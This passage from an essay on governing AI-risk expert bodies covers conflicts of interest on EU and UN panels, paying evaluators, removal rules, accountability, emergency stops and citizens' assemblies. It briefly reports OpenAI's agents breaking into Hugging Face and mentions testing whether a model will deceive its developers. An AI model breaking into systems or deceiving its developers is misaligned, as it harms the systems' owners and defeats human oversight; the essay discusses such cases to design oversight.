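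The EU bar applies only during a member's two-year term, so an expert can leave an AI company just before joining the panel and return just afterwards. Members must declare shares that might seem to compromise them, but the regulation does not expressly forbid owning shares. The regulation refers to the expert's own job and contracts so, read literally, it could allow an employee of a testing organisation that sells services to AI companies to qualify, even if those companies indirectly paid the employee's whole salary.

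Vishwarupe and colleagues only partly deal with this last problem. Their panel would have five to seven members. Academics could join if they had received no money from a leading AI developer in the previous 24 months. Members would have to stand aside from any paper whose authors they had written with in the past five years, or whose organisation employed a close relative. Researchers from testing organisations could join as long as no single developer supplied most of their organisation's funding. These rules would exclude a professor who had received one small grant from a leading developer in the previous 24 months, but would admit a researcher whose organisation received 30% of its income from each of three developers, and so 90% from the industry.

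### The UN panel's employers and donors

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates for the UN's AI panel to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. It does not require the disclosures to be published and has no rule on recusal. An assembly of member governments sets the conflict-of-interest policy for the IPCC and its counterpart on biodiversity, as Tony Oweke explains for the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN's AI panel has no such assembly, so its members would be regulating themselves if they wrote the missing rules.

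According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. A United Nations press release in July 2026 described all the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". They may serve independently in the sense that none of them formally represents an employer, but these four still receive salaries from technology companies.

The panel faced conflicts of interest when it wrote its brief on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with OpenAI. A strict recusal rule would have kept panel members who work for these three companies out of the drafting, and a panel of 40 could easily have written the brief without them. The recused members could still have answered technical questions from the others.

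In its July report, the panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from help in kind. They also found no declarations of individual members' interests, but said none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. The resolution asks for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and it is arguable whether a list of names is enough.

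(The website that published their criticism, Tech Policy Press, has also received money from the Omidyar Network. It disclosed this in one sentence under the article, so readers could take it into account.)

On 25 September, four days after the panel announced its brief on the breach, Ahmed reported in Byline Times, a British newspaper, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN explains on its website, in general terms, that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, which "helps to ensure" impartial advice. In late September, its page about the members still contained short biographies but no declarations of interest. The UN may therefore have collected every form the resolution requires without giving the public any way to judge them.

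Links between AI companies and the donors who fund AI safety research are easy to find. LawZero, the non-profit organisation of which Yoshua Bengio is co-president, named Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, among its first backers in 2025. Tallinn led a large investment in Anthropic in 2021. This doesn't show that the money affected Bengio's judgement, and even the direction of any bias is hard to predict. An investor in Anthropic might benefit from harsh findings about OpenAI but lose from rules that slowed every developer. Someone who donated out of fear of AI might want those rules anyway. A published declaration of interests would let readers consider these possibilities for themselves.

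Ties to governments can raise the same suspicion, as when Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee. The resolution bars UN employees but not government employees.

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts with the power to require recusal. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money can be matched to a particular report. They also note that the panel warned that many safety assessments come from the companies that build the systems, but relied heavily on such evidence in its own report. Declarations would not solve this problem, because even 40 people with no ties to industry would have to use figures that companies had chosen to release.

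### Who pays the evaluators

A disclosure form shows whether an evaluator has a financial reason to please a company. But a company that can choose its evaluator may get a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that a model is dangerous and that any competent evaluator has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the company may ask five evaluators in turn and publish only the result it likes, the chance that at least one of them passes the model is

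1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Asking five evaluators instead of one has raised the company's chance of a false pass from 10% to 41%, although it has bribed nobody and none of the five has anything to disclose. This assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are independent. If they all used the same flawed test, asking more of them would help the company less.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare the present market for testing AI models to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient, and investors trusted ratings that understated the risk. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in AI, where developers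 usually decide who tests their models and what the testers may see and publish.

Kalkar and colleagues study independent verification organisations, expert bodies that would be licensed to check whether an AI system meets set standards. California passed a law in September 2026 under which organisations can earn this status by showing expertise and independence, but it doesn't require any developer to use one. Kalkar and colleagues propose changing how these organisations are chosen and paid. Companies would have to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale, into a common fund. A separate administrator would pick a qualified organisation for each job and pay it from the fund. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator. Some of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither a funder nor the original evaluator could veto.

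An experiment in India gives good evidence for something similar. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that plants were just within the legal limits when they were not. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on a trial with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also rechecked some of the readings, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

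The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the common pool. Rechecking may have been just as important, and a smokestack's emissions are much easier to measure twice than the chance that an AI model will deceive its developers. But the effect is large, and nothing comparable exists for disclosure.

The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite fall short of their proposal. American companies pay a compulsory fee to support the board that oversees auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. The trust protects members from dismissal by Meta, but the board would eventually run out of money if Meta stopped adding to the trust.

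Compulsory fees can also give an industry some influence as a group. Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992, and the agency negotiates the terms with them every five years. The FDA agreed to meet review deadlines in return. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. A legislature that sets up a fund for AI testing could avoid some of this by setting the fees itself and refusing to negotiate how quickly evaluators must finish.

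Evaluators also have an interest, because companies will have to pay for more testing if evaluators find more dangers. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so their own field would receive the money. They propose reducing one form of this conflict by forbidding evaluators to sell a company advice on fixing the faults they find, much as American law limits what else auditors can sell to their clients.

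An expert panel could use a common fund in the same way to pay both its members and its staff. The United Nations says members of its panel are unpaid, while the EU pays members of its own panel for tasks that the AI Office requests. Unpaid service saves money but favours people whose employers or donors will cover their time, and conflict-of-interest rules are meant to control those ties.

### Ties of belief and career

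An expert with no shares or industry grants may still have a lot to lose from a finding. A researcher who has warned about AI takeover for twenty years would lose standing if the danger turned out to be small, and an engineer who has spent a career building AI would have to accept that the work had endangered people if it turned out to be large. Both experts may also depend on donors or employers who chose them partly for their beliefs.

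The IPCC's policy separates bias from conflicts of interest. Someone who strongly holds a view they think is correct, without standing to gain from it personally, has a bias but not a conflict. The IPCC tries to manage bias by choosing authors with different perspectives. This is sensible, but career interests fall between the two categories, since a scientist's sincere opinion may also bring in grants and invitations.

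Rules on financial conflicts work because officials can check payslips, set dollar limits and establish when a tie ended. Beliefs have no amount or end date, so a 24-month waiting period would make no sense for them. Almost everyone who has studied a catastrophic risk has an opinion about it, so excluding people with opinions would exclude almost all the experts. Kalkar and colleagues, who make detailed proposals on financial conflicts, say that researchers still need to work out how to gauge political and ideological ones. For now, they would have evaluators state their value judgements openly and record which evidence supports each finding.

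Some bodies have rules about their advisers' opinions. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides which treatments the health service should offer, asks its advisers to declare if they have published a clear opinion on the matter under review or hold office in a group that campaigns on it. The institute can then limit their part in the decision. If a panel on AI risk excluded such people, it would lose both Bengio and his best-known critics. It could more easily ask members to list the open letters they have signed and the groups they support, most of which are already public.

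Future jobs are even harder to handle, because a declaration covers only past and present interests. A young researcher on a panel may hope to work for an AI company that pays several times a university salary, or for a foundation that funds safety research, and so may avoid offending either. The body's founder could forbid members to take such jobs for a year or two after they leave. But few people would accept that restriction for an unpaid seat, so the body would probably have to pay its members.

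## Setting terms, removal and accountability

An expert with no money at stake can still lose a seat for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Members' independence therefore depends as much on who can remove them, refuse them a second term, cut their budget or close the body as on who chose them. JASON survived two cancelled contracts only because another part of the government funded it.

A government can disable an expert body by blocking appointments to it, without dismissing anyone. The seven members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body made binding rulings on trade disputes and could serve two four-year terms. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for one member, Seung Wha Chang, because it objected to rulings he had helped to make. The other members could infer that their own rulings might affect whether they were reappointed. The United States later blocked all new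 appointments, and by December 2019 the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear an appeal.

Non-renewable terms remove part of this threat, though they also force good members to leave. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which hears complaints from people harmed by the Bank's projects, has three members who serve for five years, cannot serve again and may never work for the Bank afterwards. The Bank's directors can dismiss them only for cause.

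### How long it takes to replace a majority

Under *removal at will*, the appointing authority can dismiss a member without giving a reason. Under *removal for cause*, it must first show a reason such as misconduct or neglect of duty. A *fixed term* sets the date when a seat becomes vacant, but it protects a member only if nobody can end it early. *Staggered terms* are fixed terms that end on different dates.

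Suppose a new president wants to choose five of a board's nine members, a majority, and nobody resigns. In the first three rows of the table, the president can remove members only for cause, and no member has done anything wrong.

| Rule | Wait to fill five seats | Seats filled in a four-year presidency |
|---|---|---|
| Six-year terms that all end together | 0 to 6 years | Nine or none |
| Six-year terms, three ending every two years | 2 to 4 years | Six |
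| Nine-year terms, one ending every year | 4 to 5 years | Four |
| Removal at will | None | Nine |

Staggering reduces the role of luck but doesn't lengthen the average wait, which is three years under either of the first two rules if the president takes office at a random point in the cycle. When all the terms end together, the president has a two-in-three chance of choosing the whole board and a one-in-three chance of choosing nobody. A founder who wants to stop any one president from choosing a majority needs longer terms as well. Governors of the US Federal Reserve have 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, but many governors leave early, which gives presidents more seats to fill than the schedule alone would.

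The UN's AI panel resembles the first row because all 40 members' terms end in February 2029. The EU's panel also resembles the first row, and the European Commission can dismiss members for breaking its rules.

A rule that members can be removed only "for cause" protects them only as far as courts enforce it. American law lets the president remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said Trump had given no cause. The Supreme Court has been narrowing such protections since 2020, so anyone setting up an American agency can't count on them.

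International officials are not much safer from dismissal. In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its head, José Bustani, about three years before his term ended. The United States, which led the campaign against him, accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said he was really removed for trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to inspectors while Washington was considering war. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then he had been replaced.

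Secure terms also make it hard to remove members who turn out to be incompetent or too close to an industry. This is partly why Tucker would insulate an agency only if legislators could state its goal and judge its results. Advisers seem to need less protection than regulators, since a minister who dislikes their advice can reject it. But a minister may still prefer advisers who agree, because their endorsement makes a decision more credible.

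### Seventeen vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has recommended vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. A recommendation binds nobody until the CDC's director adopts it, after which most health insurers must cover the vaccine.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. HHS (2025), the department Kennedy runs, said the purpose was to restore public trust, and that the committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp" for companies seeking profits. HHS also objected that the Biden administration had appointed all 17, including 13 in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Kennedy repeated this argument in a newspaper article quoted in Fortune's *RFK Jr tosses all 17 members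 CDC vaccine advisory committee* (2025).

The complaint about timing has some force. If the committee's four-year terms had been evenly staggered, Kennedy would have chosen a majority by 2027 at the latest. The claim about industry is weaker, since Genevieve Kanter and colleagues (2025) found that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Neither complaint explains why all 17 members had to be dismissed at once. Epocrates' *RFK Jr abruptly dismisses all members of CDC vaccine panel* reports that Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, called the dismissals a "coup", and that the president of the American Medical Association warned that preventable diseases could return faster.

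The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had probably broken the law requiring advisory committees to be fairly balanced. Murphy examined the new members' qualifications one by one and blocked 13 of the 15 appointments. CIDRAP's *Vaccine lawsuit against Kennedy could reach Supreme Court* quotes the judge's view that the 13 "appear distinctly unqualified". Murphy also suspended the new committee's votes and the government's January decision, made without properly consulting the committee, to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines.

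The order was preliminary, meant to last while the case continues. The judge found that the medical groups were likely to win, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). The order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members, so the committee had too few members to vote.

The government appealed only against the block on its appointments. Its lawyers argue in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that judges should not vet the members of advisory committees, and that Murphy blocked some people without finding them unqualified. They say a court should at most block as many appointments as it takes to restore balance. Some of the appeal judges also had doubts about the order. At the hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said, "It's hard to know precisely what harm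 this relief was designed to address" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).

By then the committee had not met since the March ruling. *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill* (Stobbe, 2026) had reported in September that decisions on vaccines had stopped. The order allows Kennedy to appoint other people, but CIDRAP reports that the medical groups would probably challenge any appointee who had not gone through the established procedure. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) says the health department is taking nominations until 31 December 2026. In June the department gave the committee a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines.

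Kennedy could dismiss the whole committee in a day, but the legal requirement for balanced membership limited his power to choose replacements. An official who wanted to stop new recommendations could still dismiss everyone and appoint nobody. The founder of an expert body could prevent this by letting dismissed members serve until qualified successors take their seats, unless they were dismissed for misconduct.

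In the United States, giving such a committee more independence could create a different legal problem. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the appointments to a similar panel on preventive medicine, whose advice also determines what insurers must cover. It did so partly because the health secretary could remove the panel's members at will and review their recommendations. If the secretary had lacked that control, the Constitution might have required the president to nominate the members and the Senate to confirm them.

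Members can also resign in protest. *Bespoke science*, a study of Covid-19 advisory committees, describes how 13 of the 17 members of Poland's Medical Council resigned in January 2022 because the government ignored their advice and tolerated officials who spoke against vaccines. The resignations showed the public that something was wrong, but they also made it easier for the government to disband the council. The prime minister set up another one on the same day.

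### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had far more formal power than any vaccine adviser. In November 2023 a non-profit board of six people controlled the company. The directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. On 17 November four of them, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman, the sixth director, as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

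Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they would soon have a chance to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, under a new three-person board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

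OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They lost the dispute because they could not keep the company's staff or Microsoft's computers, and the company was worth little without them. The CDC's vaccine advisers were in an even weaker position because they were part-time volunteers and the agency could keep running without them.

It is still unclear whether the directors were right to remove Altman. A law firm that reviewed the decision for the new board concluded in 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal and that concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products had not caused it. Toner said later that year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If her account is accurate, the directors had a good reason to act, but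 they hadn't explained it to the employees whose support they needed.

The trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors could face the same problem. If they want their power to work in practice, they need to decide beforehand who would run the company after a dismissal and how they would explain the dismissal to the staff.

### Who can demand an explanation

Schmidt and Wood use the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens's three-part definition of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, which might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a group of fellow professionals. The actor must inform the forum and answer its questions, and may then face consequences.

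The 17 vaccine advisers were dismissed without a hearing. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but gave outsiders almost no information. The UN's AI panel answers governments' questions but faces few consequences before the General Assembly's review in 2027.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses Bovens's definition of accountability to rate several ways of governing AI. Rost rates accountability as strong for AI medical devices in the United States, where regulators publish summaries of their decisions, collect reports of harm and can recall a product. The rating is weaker for software that helps judges sentence criminals, because trade secrecy hides how the software works and nobody has to answer for its mistakes. These are one analyst's ratings, and they mostly concern whether regulators can hold the makers of a product to account. A founder has to ask separately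 who can hold the regulators to account.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), distinguish two models of accountability. In the *delegation* model, power-holders answer to whoever entrusted them with power, and in the *participation* model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. In a democracy these are roughly the same people, since voters both delegate power and live with the results. In a global institution they can be very different. Rich governments hold most of the votes at the World Bank, while the people who lose their homes to a dam it has paid for may live in a poor country. The Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993 after protests over a dam on India's Narmada river. The panel gives such people a forum, but it can only investigate and report, and the Bank's directors still decide what to do.

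The vaccine case is a legal version of the same dispute. Woodward and Zorn argue that doctors and patients can suffer harm only after the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, so the choice of members injures nobody and nobody can sue over it. On that view, the committee's members answer to the secretary and the president. Murphy let the case proceed because people with a direct interest in a committee's work have a stake in whether its membership is balanced. If the appeals court disagrees, the people most affected by the committee's advice will lose their main way to challenge the choice of members.

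A global body with binding power over AI would have this problem on a much larger scale. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General would answer to the United States and China. That counts as accountability under the delegation model, but a person in Kenya who feared a runaway AI system, or needed a medicine that AI might discover, would have no forum to go to.

### Instruments and the failures they address

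Publishing reasons helps outsiders hold a panel to account for decisions they can't test. A panel that stops an AI project should say what evidence it relied on, how likely it thought a disaster was and what would change its mind. Without this information, the people reviewing the decision hardly know what to ask.

Recording dissent guards against false agreement, which is hard to detect when a report gives only a "broad consensus". The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. Publishing the whole discussion is riskier. Members of the equivalent American committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings existed, and soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that after this change, less experienced members came better prepared but became more reluctant to depart from the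 general view. A founder could have the expert body publish votes and written dissents quickly but keep its discussions private for some years.

An appeal can correct a mistake that harms a particular person or company, but usually only one side can bring one. A developer whose project an agency has stopped can point to its losses, while people endangered by a project the agency allowed may not be able to prove harm until it is too late. Officials then learn that only refusals get them into court. Allowing a public advocate to appeal against permits would make the legal pressure on officials more balanced.

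Elected politicians need a way to override experts who are competent but whose values the public does not share. For example, the British Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. An order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it, and no government has ever issued one. The procedure is public and awkward enough to discourage casual use, but it leaves the final decision with elected politicians.

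Expiry dates stop bodies and powers from outliving their purpose, but they also give whoever controls renewal an easy way to get rid of a critic. American advisory committees generally lapse after two years unless the government renews them. *Expertise at Risk* (Rangan, 2025) counted 79 of the health department's 268 committees as terminated and 23 as inactive by July 2025. Automatic expiry therefore suits an emergency power better than it suits a body that has to tell the government things it doesn't want to hear.

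### The outside review of the climate panel

Outside review can find mistakes that insiders share. In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report and had no good scientific basis. Some reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. The error became a scandal in early 2010. That March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the panel worked.

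Its committee of 12, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010. The committee considered the IPCC successful overall but thought its management had not kept up with its workload. Besides a policy on conflicts of interest, it recommended editors with more authority to make sure authors answered reviewers, clearer rules on describing uncertainty, a limit of one term for the chair, and an executive committee that included outsiders.

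Over the next two years the IPCC's member governments adopted the conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors, new guidance on uncertainty, and a one-term limit that applied in most circumstances. They created an executive committee but put no outsiders on it. Pachauri, already in a second term, stayed until 2015.

The reviewers could recommend changes but not order them. Their report had an effect because the governments that could change the rules were embarrassed and wanted a remedy. The report covered only procedure, so it could not show whether the IPCC's science was right. A Dutch government agency checked the regional findings separately and found several errors, none of which undermined the main conclusions.

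### When there is no time to ask

All these instruments take time, which officials may not have in an emergency, and publishing their reasons might help an attacker. These are serious objections, but a decision made fast and in secret is also more likely to be wrong.

Grant and Keohane point out that accountability works after the fact. The prospect of a penalty can make people careful, but imposing it can't undo a pandemic. When a mistake would be irreversible, experts have to be questioned before they act.

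The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised NASA to wait for warmer weather, because cold could stiffen the rubber seals. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The people who gave the final approval never heard about the disagreement, though telling them would have taken only a minute. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

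*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a different lesson from space flight. Before a launch, controllers ask each station in turn whether to proceed, and a single "no-go" delays the launch. Suppose ten people each independently have a 50% chance of noticing a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If one objection is enough, they will catch the danger 99.9% of the time, but they will also stop 40% of safe launches. If six objections are needed, they will stop almost no safe launches, but they will catch the danger only 38% of the time. It is therefore a good rule to let one person force a pause of a day or two, but not to let one person impose a ban.

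Stopping an activity can also be risky. In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, while the virus was killing thousands of Europeans a day. An emergency body should have to give reasons whether it stops an activity, permits it or decides to do nothing.

Secrecy can usually be partial. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain kept the names of its emergency scientific advisers and their minutes secret. It began publishing both in May 2020, and the advisers carried on working. When the information is more dangerous, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, members could still record their reasons and dissents at the time. Reviewers with security clearance could read them within days, and the rest could become public on a date fixed in advance.

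### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop a dangerous AI project, who outside it can, and what happens when AI develops faster than anyone can check it. They want companies to start by publishing the answers, with names, dates and evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop a project.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would next place a team of supervisors inside each leading AI company. Amodei has already offered outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The proposal would also pay the supervisors from a common fund and give them the authority to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a very capable model or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. An emergency stop would be short, and only a separate independent body could extend it. The company would have a right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode the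 supervisors would have to put their name and reasons on record.

One test of whether such supervisors are independent is to ask who appoints them, who pays them and who can dismiss them. The vaccine committee fails badly, because one secretary appoints and dismisses its members and the secretary's department funds it. OpenAI's board did well on two of the three questions, since nobody outside it could appoint or dismiss a director, but it still lost within a week. A founder should therefore also ask whose cooperation the body needs and whether those people could leave.

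Supervisors may also fail to use the power they have. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and taken many smaller measures, but the bank still collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that someone could review those decisions too.

The plan for the independent body is less complete. It lists the kinds of people who should have seats but does not specify who would choose them. The body would have five to seven members with fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. This keeps companies and ministers out of removal decisions, but it also lets a majority expel a dissenter. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the body's money, though five companies could still supply all of it.

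Most of the four researchers' evidence is a set of fifty older practices, from football refereeing to bank supervision. They present these as illustrations, not as proof that the same methods would work for AI. As they disclose, three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so those three have an interest in more decisions being reviewed.

They concede that somebody would have to check the independent body too, and that every checker would need another checker. The minister choosing a virologist faces the same problem at the start of a member's term, and here it arises at the end. As a partial remedy, they propose that the body publish its funding, decisions and mistakes, and close after two years if no company or investor has taken part.

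Oversight with no final overseer can still give some protection if the overseers don't all depend on the same person. Kennedy could dismiss 17 advisers but not Murphy, and Murphy could block appointments but could not prevent three other judges from reviewing the order. The founder of a new body could apply the same principle to removals by letting the members or the appointing authority propose one and requiring an outside tribunal to confirm it before the member has to leave.

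## Giving the public a part and measuring whether it accepts the body

An expert body may answer to a minister, a court and a tribunal while the public has no say in what it does. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to discuss experts' recommendations, but citizens could also take on more specific jobs.

The public's most important role is to set the acceptable level of risk. Citizens would choose *k*, the number of needlessly stopped projects that together are as bad as one disaster, and experts would work out which projects cross the resulting threshold. Few people have such a number in mind, and their answers would probably shift with the wording. It might be easier to ask whether they would delay 50 harmless vaccine projects to prevent one laboratory escape, and then vary the number.

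Citizens could also choose between proposals that experts have drafted. Suppose one group of virologists proposes banning a type of experiment and another proposes allowing it in three high-security laboratories. Citizens who could not design a laboratory can still weigh the experiment's benefits against its danger, although whoever drafts the options keeps much of the power. Or citizens could question experts in public, which would force the experts to explain themselves in plain words.

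Finally, citizens could help select the members. California uses screening and a lottery to fill the commission that draws its electoral districts. State auditors pick the 60 best applicants, and leaders of the legislature can remove up to 24 of them. A random draw from the rest fills eight seats, and those eight members choose the other six. A founder could fill an expert panel in a similar way, with citizens among the screeners. The draw would make it hard for anyone to arrange a majority, but screeners who preferred candidates worried about catastrophic risk would still bias the pool toward them.

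People who believe in public deliberation must still decide which of these jobs to give the public, as Xiyue (2026) points out about AI in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*.

### From a lottery to a recommendation

*Sortition* means choosing people by lottery, usually so that together they resemble the population. Ancient Athens filled its council of 500 by lottery. The best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, in which a randomly chosen group learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. Its members do not have to raise money or please a party to get their seats.

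In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held an assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 names from these volunteers, setting each person's chance of selection according to age, sex, education and political views.

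The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education were 44% of the survey's respondents, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. But organisers can't correct for a trait they haven't recorded. Only about 2.5% of people who got a letter volunteered, and they may have been more curious or more worried about AI than those who didn't.

Chance can also skew a group this small. A minority that makes up 5% of the population has a 13% chance of getting no seat among 40. If 45% of the public would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, a majority of a perfectly random group of 40 would support it about one time in five.

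On the first weekend, members heard from experts and two national legislators and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second, they cut these to five issues, drafted proposals in small teams and voted on the wording together. Their 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical practice and a label for work made by humans. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Loss of control is not among the assembly's five issues, though members ask in their opening message for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves.

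In other countries, such assemblies are mostly still proposals. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report calling on the British government to create a permanent one. The report came out of a meeting of stakeholders, not of people drawn by lot.

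### A hundred people for the whole world

Nobody has a list of the world's addresses, so the civil society groups that ran the 2021 Global Assembly drew locations before drawing people. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), they used NASA population density data to pick 100 points on the map. The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India. Local organisations near the points recruited 675 candidates. A second draw then selected one person for each point, so that the group would match the world's population by age, gender, education and opinion on climate change.

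The 100 members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks to discuss how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis. The Global Assembly's *People’s Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021) recommends measures such as putting climate change on the school syllabus and supporting poorer countries through the change to clean energy. The members presented an interim version to the UN climate summit in Glasgow on 1 November and approved the final one on 18 December, a month after the summit ended.

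Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the experiment in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. The members matched the world's population closely on the traits the organisers had measured, far more closely than any expert panel does. Half were women, and about a third had never gone to school or had left before the age of 12.

The second stage was less random than intended, because some recruiters picked friends or colleagues even though they were supposed to avoid people they knew. They did this partly because of Covid-19 lockdowns and partly because stopping strangers in the street is dangerous in some cities. A recruiter in Latin America said the method might work in Europe, "but here, no".

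The discussions also covered a narrower range of views than the members held. At recruitment, 32% of members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. They also found little about adapting to a hotter climate and no deep criticism of capitalism. Much the same ideas were missing from the meetings of a committee of nine experts, which had decided to concentrate on what could be done within five years. Curato and colleagues conjecture that the two absences are linked. The doubters could also have kept quiet out of politeness or a wish to please the organisers.

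Members watched most of the expert testimony as recordings and could question experts directly in only one session. Many described the assembly as a classroom and treated the facilitators as teachers. They learned a lot, but people who see themselves as students are unlikely to challenge the agenda they are given.

Taking part was much harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach an internet connection and a translator, then rode back for her night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

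The assembly had little influence on the summit, as two of its organisers accepted. António Guterres endorsed it, but no government or UN body had agreed beforehand to respond to its recommendations. (The evaluators were not complete outsiders, since Nicole Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees. Their report is frank about its failures all the same.)

### A court for scientific disputes

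Citizens may find it easier to challenge experts who are already challenging each other. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a science court in which experts would argue opposing sides of a policy question and expose the assumptions and uncertainties in each other's case. A jury of randomly chosen citizens would question the experts and reach the decision. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had suggested a science court in 1967, but with scientists as judges who would rule only on the facts. Pamuk doubts that anyone can separate facts from values so neatly, for much the same reasons that make inductive risk a problem.

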